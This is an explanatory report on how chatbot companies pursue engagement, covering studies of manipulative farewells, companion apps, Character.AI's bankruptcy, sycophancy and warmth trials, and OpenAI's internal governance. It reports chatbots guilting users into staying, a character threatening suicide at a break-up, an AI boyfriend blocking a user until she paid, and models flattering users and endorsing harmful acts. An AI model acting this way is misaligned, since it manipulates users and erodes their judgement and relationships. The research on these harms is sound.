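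To measure the effect, the researchers built a companion on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

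| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something to come | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Chatbot hurt by being left | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

According to the abstract, manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×". That figure describes the rise from 0.23 messages to 3.6, and it is large because hardly anyone answered a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds. Part of that gain may come simply from leaving the conversation open. The neutral reply wished people a calm and peaceful day, which needs no answer, and the experiment did not test an ordinary, friendly question.

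Those who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people talking by making them curious. Anger partly explained why people sent more messages and wrote more words after each of the five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. In 43%, the person replied politely, sometimes even after the chatbot had "grabbed" their arm. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include protests such as "You can't stop me" in its total.

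The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long attachment. It also didn't measurably increase people's intention to leave the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. Users' complaints may therefore lead companies to drop the crude tactics but keep the most effective one.

These were single sessions with paid participants whom the researchers had told to say goodbye. The researchers didn't track whether participants came back, and retention is what matters most to an app with a flat subscription. At a cent each, three extra messages would cost such an app about three cents and earn it no revenue unless the person stayed subscribed longer.

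### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker's September 2026 study covers AI relationships that lasted from a month to two years. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries for about an hour each. All were aged 18 to 25 when their relationships began. Thirteen also filled in a diary with 13 prompts, such as a bedtime conversation, and added screenshots of their chats. The researchers then looked for recurring themes without starting from a fixed list. Six of the 16 had dated a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, instead of using a companion app.

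Designers call an interface that manipulates people a "deceptive pattern" (or "dark pattern"). One example is a button for declining a discount that reads "No, I like paying full price". Chen and Hiniker define *relationship-based* deceptive patterns as ones that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships", so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. People naturally answer questions, comfort someone who seems hurt and make up after a quarrel. A product can trigger these habits even when no one is there to benefit from them.

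One student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he tried to find out what was wrong. When a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI character, it threatened suicide. Another user had written the character, basing it on someone from a book, so the company may not have planned its behaviour, but the company ran the service that delivered the threat. The woman said she was now scared to try an AI relationship again.

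The clearest evidence on money comes from one participant, whose app, BIMOBIMO, gave her a daily allowance of free messages. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and she used up her allowance trying to win him back and then had to pay for more. This pricing means a quarrel can earn the company money, whereas under a flat subscription it only adds to computing costs. Her account shows that the incentive exists, but not that the company made its characters quarrelsome on purpose. The company could investigate by checking whether arguments are more common just before users reach the limit than at other times.

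Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". They have better evidence that companions behave this way than that companies designed them to. They had no access to the companies' instructions or measurements, and they saw mainly the parts of conversations that participants chose to share. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships and may be unusually committed. Sixteen interviews can show that a pattern occurs but not how often.

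### Character.AI's failure

Character.AI's failure to prosper suggests that users' attachment does not reliably produce profit. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Futurism reported that Google rehired Character.AI's founders the following year in a deal worth $2.7 billion, and that the company began to move from building its own models to using open ones.

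By early 2025 Character.AI had 20 million monthly users. Its annualised revenue was about $30 million, mostly from a $9.99 monthly subscription with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. That is about $1.50 per user per year. Even if all of it had come from subscriptions, only about one user in eighty would have been paying, compared with roughly one in twelve for ChatGPT. At a cent a reply, $1.50 pays for 150 replies, which a devoted user could get through in a few evenings. Character.AI's replies may have cost less, but a companion's computing bill still grows with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out.

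Families had also sued the company over teenagers' suicides and self-harm. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company limited these chats until then, at first to two hours a day, and introduced age checks. It planned to offer teenagers other ways to use its characters, such as making videos and stories.

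On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company described its user base as "large and engaged" but said that high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators had left it without enough cash. According to Koebler, the company also said its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems, and making the product worse to save money had not rescued it. The company therefore failed not only because of lawsuits but also because it could not charge enough for the attention it attracted.

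A buyer called Smirks and Pangs agreed in November to pay $10 million for the platform. An auction raised the price to more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The two bids total about a twentieth of the 2023 valuation. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

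The sale of Character.ai shows that the company controls a companion's memory. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of the nine conditions that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set for handling users' data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November agreement depended on a court order that would move people's chats without asking for their consent again, and that the agreement's privacy promises ended when the sale closed.

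Character.AI responds that it is selling to a company that will run the platform, Smirks and Pangs, and not to a data buyer. The data has to be transferred if users are to keep their characters and chat histories, and under-18s' accounts and data will be excluded. This is a reasonable defence, since the company had warned in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable bid. Users can also export their data or delete their accounts, but those who confided in a character in 2023 had no say in who would own their conversations in 2027.

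### Do agents need attention?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put its companions inside the general Grok app. One of them pushed flirtatious, sexually explicit role-play, and the iPhone version of the app was reportedly rated as suitable for children as young as 12 when the companion appeared, Knox and colleagues write. A companion inside a larger app doesn't have to cover its own computing costs if it helps to sell the whole subscription. It can also reach people who installed the app for homework.

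Personal agents offer practical help more than companionship. OpenAI's Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, Fortune reported that month. They compete with Meta's agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many people kept using Muse.

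An agent that does its job should reduce the time people spend with it. This is the strongest argument for OpenAI's claim that less time in a product can be a sign of success.

But a company that sells an agent still wants its users to renew, and their dependence on the agent can keep them subscribed. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has spent six hours connecting accounts to an agent and teaching it their preferences. A rival's agent would save them half an hour a month more than the one they have. If they had to repeat the setup, they would need 12 months to recover the six hours, and most people won't bother. The first company can then let its agent fall behind or raise the price without losing many customers. The problem wouldn't show up in measures of time spent or return visits.

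Access also changes what the company can learn and influence. An agent that reads email and pays bills may collect data on what a person buys, from whom and at what price. OpenAI's rule of answer independence covers what ChatGPT tells people. Someone using a purchasing agent also needs to know why it chose one shop over another, and may never look at the alternatives. Meta already uses conversations with its assistant to select ads, so it would have an obvious incentive to use purchase records too.

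Companies can still compete for users' attention through agents. An agent allowed to act without being asked always has some reason to contact the user. A request to approve a payment is necessary, for example, but the company could add a suggestion or an offer to it.

### The case for personalisation

Chatbots should keep some memory and warmth, because both can help users. People who struggle to write or to organise their days benefit most from software that already knows their circumstances. Memory also helps with ordinary work, since a novelist doesn't want to reintroduce the characters every morning. Even companions that make false claims about themselves can help. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man, had a companion with an invented biography about growing up autistic in an unsympathetic family. He said the conversations helped his mental health and were worth the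 $40 he paid. Studies of loneliness also find some benefits.

Adults are free to choose their companions, even if other people find the choice sad or distasteful. Some want romance or explicit pictures, and one man picked Kindroid because it would make pictures that Replika and Nomi would not. A regulator who banned jealous characters would also ban a common part of romantic fiction.

Knox and colleagues raise the main difficulty with this argument, which is that people also have preferences about their preferences. Someone may want a cigarette now and also want to stop smoking. Freedom of choice supports letting adults end a relationship with a chatbot as much as it supports letting them start one. An app that tries to make users feel guilty for leaving is therefore hard to defend on these grounds, unless they have asked for that as part of a story. Even then, the app could step out of the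 story when the user really wants to leave.

### Designs that keep the benefits

The easiest fix is to remove emotional appeals from a chatbot's replies when users say goodbye. Flourish made none in its 200 test conversations, and removing them doesn't require changing a chatbot's memory or personality. Outsiders can check for these appeals by repeating the audit. A chatbot can still ask a closing question when it needs the answer. Companies can limit notifications to purposes the user has chosen and send them in the app's name, so that people get "Your 6 p.m. reminder" rather than a message from a character saying it misses them.

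Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions match the user's level of intimacy instead of always trying to raise it, and that they accept a break-up gracefully. Knox and colleagues suggest giving some companions a natural ending. They point to the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet. Neglected Tamagotchis died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and moved out. Users who had grown attached to a companion might object strongly if it left, so a company would do better to offer such an ending than to impose it.

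Portable memory would do the most to make it easier to switch companion apps. Character.AI lets people download their data, but a file that no other app can read doesn't help them switch. Knox and colleagues note that the industry has no standard for moving a companion between services. A useful export would contain the facts a chatbot has stored and the description of its persona, in a form the user can read and correct before transferring it. It would also be dangerous if the wrong people got it, since it might hold years of confessions. A dishonest app could collect these files by offering a free month to anyone who uploads one.

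For an agent, the equivalent is a plain list of its connected accounts, regular tasks and upcoming deadlines, with permissions that expire unless the user renews them. In the example above, such a list might cut setup from six hours to one. The better agent would then make up the time spent switching in two months instead of twelve, and the first company would have to do the work well to keep its customer.

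## What do engaging chatbots do to the people who use them?

Evidence about how chatbots affect their users comes from case reports of what happened to particular people, company statistics on how often something appears in conversations, surveys comparing people who use chatbots in different ways, and randomised trials. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each participant a chatbot. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a clear difference at the end probably comes from the chatbot.

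Case reports can show how a problem develops. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who already used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most had started with tasks such as work or school assignments and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. One realised this only after wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting. The study can't show how common the experience is, because it had only 18 participants and recruited them because they used chatbots this way. Shen and colleagues studied 334 Reddit entries, but they found them by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", which leaves out people who use a chatbot without trouble.

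### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI has the conversations of all its users, so it can count rare events that no outside researcher could. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many weekly users show three kinds of warning sign. Altman had put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million a week earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, which gives these totals:

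| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added together because one person may show more than one sign. OpenAI counted 560,000 people who showed possible signs of an emergency, whatever they had come to ChatGPT for, though Windows Central described them as people turning to it for mental health help.

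OpenAI's estimates have no baseline, because it published neither a comparison with non-users nor figures over time. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are seriously ill in a given week, and most of them would be ill even if ChatGPT didn't exist. If 0.07% of similar people who don't use chatbots would show the same signs, ChatGPT may have no effect on psychosis, but if the usual rate is half that, the figure is alarming.

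OpenAI also warned that its software flags some people wrongly. In an invented example, if 0.03% of users were in a psychotic or manic state, and the software caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.04% of everyone else, it would flag about 216,000 people correctly and 320,000 by mistake. The total would be close to the published 0.07%, but three in five of the people flagged would not be ill. The published figure could also be too low, since people in distress may not mention it to a chatbot.

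OpenAI said in the same announcement that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. That figure measures how well ChatGPT's replies met OpenAI's own guidelines, not whether users got better. The clinicians who graded the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Why lonely heavy users prove little

In a study reported in November 2026, Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 young people online. About 33% said they had an AI companion, and 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Those figures don't measure how companions affect the people who use them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that other studies have linked companion use with greater loneliness.

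That link doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, because something else could cause both heavy use and loneliness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chatbot users, 200 have just moved to a new city. Moving makes people lonely, so 60% of the movers are lonely, compared with 15% of the rest. Movers also have more empty evenings, so half of them use the chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the rest. A survey would find that 40% of heavy users are lonely (72 of 180), compared with about 20% of light users (168 of 820), even though the chatbot has made nobody lonelier.

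Researchers can ask about recent moves and adjust for them, but they can't ask about everything. Following the same people over time helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use went with slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the start. Heavy users also spent less time with other people, which statistically accounted for most of the link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so losing a friend between surveys could have produced the same pattern. Nearly two thirds of the original group also did not answer the second survey.

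Estimates of how many people are attached to AI depend heavily on the question asked. OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers conversations in which someone seems to favour ChatGPT over real relationships, their wellbeing or their obligations. Among about 2,000 UK adults surveyed, 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

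The best-known trial of ordinary ChatGPT use is a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three ways of talking to it (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice), for nine groups in all. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

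The assigned conditions had small and mixed effects. At equal amounts of use, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4.

More attention has gone to the finding that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to nearly 28. Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT, so this finding is a correlation and has the same weakness as the survey of people who had moved. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season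 or the holidays could explain why loneliness fell slightly across all participants over the four weeks.

Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it looks. People given the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those given text, and the researchers then compared the groups at equal usage time. Someone who spends only four minutes with a voice that most people use for six may be unusually busy or sociable, so matching people by time can bring back the differences that random assignment had removed.

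The engaging voice raised the time people spent with the chatbot each day by about 40% over text, but at average levels of use it did not increase dependence. So a design that holds attention is not automatically harmful, at least over a month and at a few minutes a day.

### Flattering advice and unmade apologies

The evidence about what flattery does to people's judgement is firmer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since it matches the average gap across their three sets of questions.

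When users made ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. In a second set of 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

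The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. People in the first group rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

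The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Half of those who got a flattering reply admitted fault or apologised in a letter to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who got a critical one. The effect was the same whether participants believed the reply came from a person or a machine.

Participants also preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its answers 9% higher for quality in the live conversations, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. A company that judges new models by ratings or return visits would count these results as improvements. Its data would not show the harm to a friend who never gets an apology, because the friend isn't part of the conversation. The user is unlikely to report that harm either, since many participants described the flattering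 chatbot as objective or fair.

These experiments compared flattery with disapproval but not with a neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people each had a single conversation about a conflict. They blamed the other person no more after flattery than after neutral replies, and were just as able to take that person's perspective. The researchers asked different questions from Cheng and colleagues, but their result suggests that some of the earlier effect came from the criticism.

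Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and the rest had no chatbot. The flattered group ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent no less time with other people and their mood was no worse, but by the end they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers chose topics in which flattery was likely to do damage, such as ending a friendship.

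In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but they didn't say its advice was more useful. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

### Wanting more while liking it less

Chatbots can appeal to people through warmth as well as flattery. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same Llama model by varying the strength of a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The versions ranged from cold and formal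 to one that joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in building a relationship.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people would keep wanting a chatbot even as they liked it less, as can happen in addiction. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had become less appealing and the cold ones more so. Yet people with warm versions felt more sadness each week when the conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future, both by about 6 points.

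Conversations with the warm versions lifted people's mood slightly at the time, but the lift shrank over the month. At the end, the warm and cold groups did not differ in anxiety, depression, loneliness or social connection. People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

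About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about stopping. One more person fitted this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. "Dependence" would be too strong a word for this pattern, because the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and because the researchers set the schedule, so nobody could show attachment by using it more.

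A company that tested a warm model for only a few days would see its early appeal but miss the decline. Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of warmth. The researchers scored typical models released in 2025 a little below that level, so a company that tuned its model for appeal would probably make it warmer.

Memory seems to matter less than warmth. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, which made it seem more like a friend but did not affect their mental health. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. Five days is too short to test whether years of stored memories make a chatbot hard to leave.

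### What happens when people stop

Most people use ChatGPT for practical tasks, and the newest large trial tested whether that kind of use affects them too. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks, or for one day in the control group. About 84% of the participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for cheating.

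Loneliness fell in the two-week group by 0.10 of a standard deviation more than in the control group. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also met more people face to face. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. The group did not work longer hours, and their mood and general wellbeing did not change. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again.

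The results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and some may have expected a break from technology to do them good. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6, which probably explains why 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the others. The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results. Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial left out the people most attached to AI.

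People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, but those who had held an account for longer did. This suggests that hours of use may be a poor measure of harm. Someone who asks a chatbot only five short questions a day may lose the most contact with colleagues, if those questions used to start conversations.

### Where chatbots help

There is also experimental evidence that companions ease loneliness. De Freitas, who led the study of manipulative farewells, published *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* with several colleagues in 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite it alongside other studies in which companions offered emotional support and made people feel heard, but they note that most of this research is short-term. A chatbot can make someone feel less lonely this evening and still leave them with fewer friends next year, so the findings don't contradict each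 other.

Trials of chatbots built for therapy have reported fewer symptoms of depression. Vecchione and colleagues note that employees of the companies that make these chatbots ran several of the studies, and that the results don't carry over to general chatbots, which weren't designed or tested as treatment. Participants in their own study still said that chatbots helped them. One had stopped going to therapy partly because of the cost, and another could not pay $200 for it. Others felt ashamed to tell a person what they told the chatbot, or didn't want to wear out their friends. Several said it helped them put their feelings into words.

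Some trials have found neither benefit nor harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

A chatbot's effect on its users may depend largely on what it replaces. Many of the people in Zhao and colleagues' trial could ask coworkers or relatives instead, and some did when they lost access to the chatbot. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had nobody to talk to. An hour with a chatbot takes some human contact away from the first group but may take very little from the second. The average effect across both groups can therefore be near zero even when some people are worse off and others are better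 off.

### Is the harm in the use or in the design?

These trials support limited conclusions about adults in the United States and Britain. Flattering advice makes people surer of themselves in a quarrel than critical advice does, and this effect does not seem to be confined to people who are isolated or unusually trusting. Warm chatbots increase attachment without improving mental health over a month. Regular users become slightly less lonely when they stop. None of the trials found that a month of ordinary use worsens the average person's mood.

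These trials could not detect the most serious reported harms, such as delusions and suicide. They recruited adults from the general public, often with safeguards, and a few hundred people per group is far too few to measure an event that affects one user in a thousand. The evidence for those harms is still case reports, lawsuits and OpenAI's counts. The trials also included no teenagers, the group for whom companion chatbots have caused the most concern.

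It is a further question whether harm comes from using a chatbot at all or from a company's efforts to increase use. The trials differ in how close they come to answering it:

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Who decided how much people used it |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | Participants, above a daily minimum |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth | Researchers |
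| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattery | Researchers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Access to AI | Researchers, who blocked it |

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of using a chatbot, so their result would apply even if the chatbot's maker had no interest in engagement. The trials of warmth and flattery isolated the effect of a design feature, because everyone followed the same schedule of conversations. But the researchers chose those features and added them through instructions or steering, rather than training a model to bring people back and seeing what it learned to do.

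Chai Research trained its scoring model on whether users kept talking, and retention rose, but the company did not measure what happened to the users. None of these studies has compared the wellbeing of two groups free to use a chatbot as much as they liked, one given a chatbot optimised for return visits and the other given the same chatbot without that optimisation.

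## What does a separate applications division change inside a lab?

An AI company could run that missing comparison on its own users, but someone inside it would have to ask for the result and act on it. A head of growth has little reason to look for a finding that might lose the company users, while a head of safety has a reason to look but may have no authority over the product. OpenAI has changed how it divides these jobs several times since 2025, when it created an applications division to build, sell and run its products.

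### The arrangement of May 2025

In the memo announcing Fidji Simo's appointment, Altman described three "pillars": research, compute and applications. Simo would lead the business and operational teams that bring OpenAI's research to the public, and would help its "traditional" company functions grow. Research, Compute and Safety Systems would continue to report directly to Altman, who said he would give them more of his attention. Safety Systems works to make models behave as intended and tests them for dangerous capabilities.

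Simo, who had sat on OpenAI's board for the previous year, started running its applications division in August 2025. She reported to Altman, who said he would stay closely involved in key decisions. If her product managers disagreed with the safety staff, Altman was the only executive with authority over both.

### Who could stop a launch?

OpenAI's published rules are clearest about catastrophic risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards on models with dangerous capabilities. The group can recommend launching the model, testing it further or protecting it better, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework's governance appendix defines leadership as the chief executive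 or someone the chief executive designates, so Altman decides unless he has delegated the decision.

These rules cover a narrow set of harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference, rather than, say, a chatbot that makes people feel guilty for leaving. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often deals with these better than testing beforehand. The framework does not list engagement as a category or mention the applications division.

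A new memory feature, a warmer personality or an extra notification would rarely come near those thresholds, and OpenAI has not published who approves such changes. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, but it did not say who would apply or could waive that rule. It has also never said who decides how much weight training gives to users' approval. Research runs the training, but the ratings and A/B tests come from the product, so either side could have a large influence on that decision.

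SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had no dedicated permanent head of preparedness, the role responsible for testing for dangerous capabilities, when it advertised for one in December 2025. One former head had moved to other work in 2024. Two executives then shared the responsibility, but one left the company and the other went to run recruiting.

### Why measured work crowds out unmeasured work

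In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. For example, teachers paid according to test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speech, which the tests don't measure.

A simplified version has one manager who divides effort between growth, *g*, and safety, *s*. Each unit of effort on growth brings the manager a reward *a*, in bonuses, promotion or praise. Each unit of effort on safety brings *b*. Because nobody can measure safety well, *b* comes only from the manager's conscience and professional pride, and the company can't easily raise it. Effort is tiring, and work on one task leaves less energy for the other:

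cost = (*g*² + *s*²) / 2 + *gs* / 2

The manager adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

*a* = *g* + *s* / 2

*b* = *s* + *g* / 2

Solving them together gives *g* = (4*a* − 2*b*) / 3 and *s* = (4*b* − 2*a*) / 3. With *b* fixed at 6, raising the reward for growth has this effect:

| Reward for growth (*a*) | Effort on growth | Effort on safety |
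|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 |

The manager cares as much about safety in the last row as in the first. Safety falls by two units for every four units of added growth, so a bigger growth bonus harms the company if a unit of safety is worth more than two units of growth. If it is worth a little less than that, the bonus may still be a mistake, because the added growth must also make up for the manager's extra effort.

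The company could try to pay for safety too, but a bad measure makes a bad bonus. For a single task, the best reward in Holmström and Milgrom's model is

reward = value / (1 + *rcσ*²)

where *r* is how much the manager dislikes uncertain pay, *c* is how quickly effort becomes costly, and *σ*² is the amount of random noise in the measure. Suppose both tasks are worth 10 and *rc* is 1. If growth has a noise of 0.25, its reward should be 8. If safety has a noise of 9, its reward should be only 1. User numbers arrive every day, but a serious accident may happen once in several years to a careful manager and never to a careless one, so a safety bonus would mostly reward luck. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task can't be measured, the employer should also weaken the reward for the measurable one, sometimes to the point of paying a fixed salary.

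They also suggest giving the two kinds of task to different people. In the example, a manager responsible only for growth, with a reward of 12, supplies 12 units of growth. A manager responsible only for safety supplies 6 units of safety. The company has to pay two managers, but rewarding growth no longer reduces safety. This is an argument for OpenAI's arrangement of May 2025, which put safety and growth under different executives.

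The example omits what happens when the two managers disagree. Suppose the safety manager finds a fault that would take a month to fix. If the growth manager decides when to launch, the 6 units of safety work may change nothing. If the safety manager decides, too many products may wait, because someone with no growth targets loses nothing when a launch is delayed. Someone senior to both has to choose, so separation only moves the trade-off up to the chief executive. At OpenAI that was Altman, who also had to use the company's growth to raise money from investors.

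How closely Simo's division fits the model depends on how OpenAI judged it, and the company has not published her targets or the terms of her bonus. Users and revenue probably mattered a great deal, since the share of people returning each day and week was already a key measure for ChatGPT. But some safety work is also measurable, such as the share of ChatGPT's replies to users in distress that meet OpenAI's guidelines. A company can reward a manager for improving that figure, though the manager may then raise it without improving the conversations as much.

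The model also assumes that the two tasks compete. If a scandal would drive customers away, careful work protects growth, so rewarding growth can also encourage careful work. This is more likely with harms that customers can see. A parent who reads about a dangerous conversation may cancel a subscription, while someone who has become slightly more dependent on a chatbot probably won't.

### What distance from research protects, and what it costs

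A popular product can pull research towards whatever its users respond to. When asked in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* whether having a billion users had been a disadvantage, Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said there was some truth in the view that OpenAI had been late to agents. He also said that chat doesn't necessarily benefit from more intelligent models, because people who use it in place of a search engine may not notice the difference. A research group that took its goals from ChatGPT's usage figures might therefore have underinvested in reasoning and coding. A research group with its own budget and chief can work on problems that most users haven't asked it to solve.

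A separate division also makes one person accountable for the product, so the public, the board and the staff know whom to question when a feature harms people. This advantage depends on that person staying in the job. Simo ran Applications for about eight months before her medical leave, and OpenAI launched Sponsored Agents and opened its Dots agents to ordinary subscribers after she had gone.

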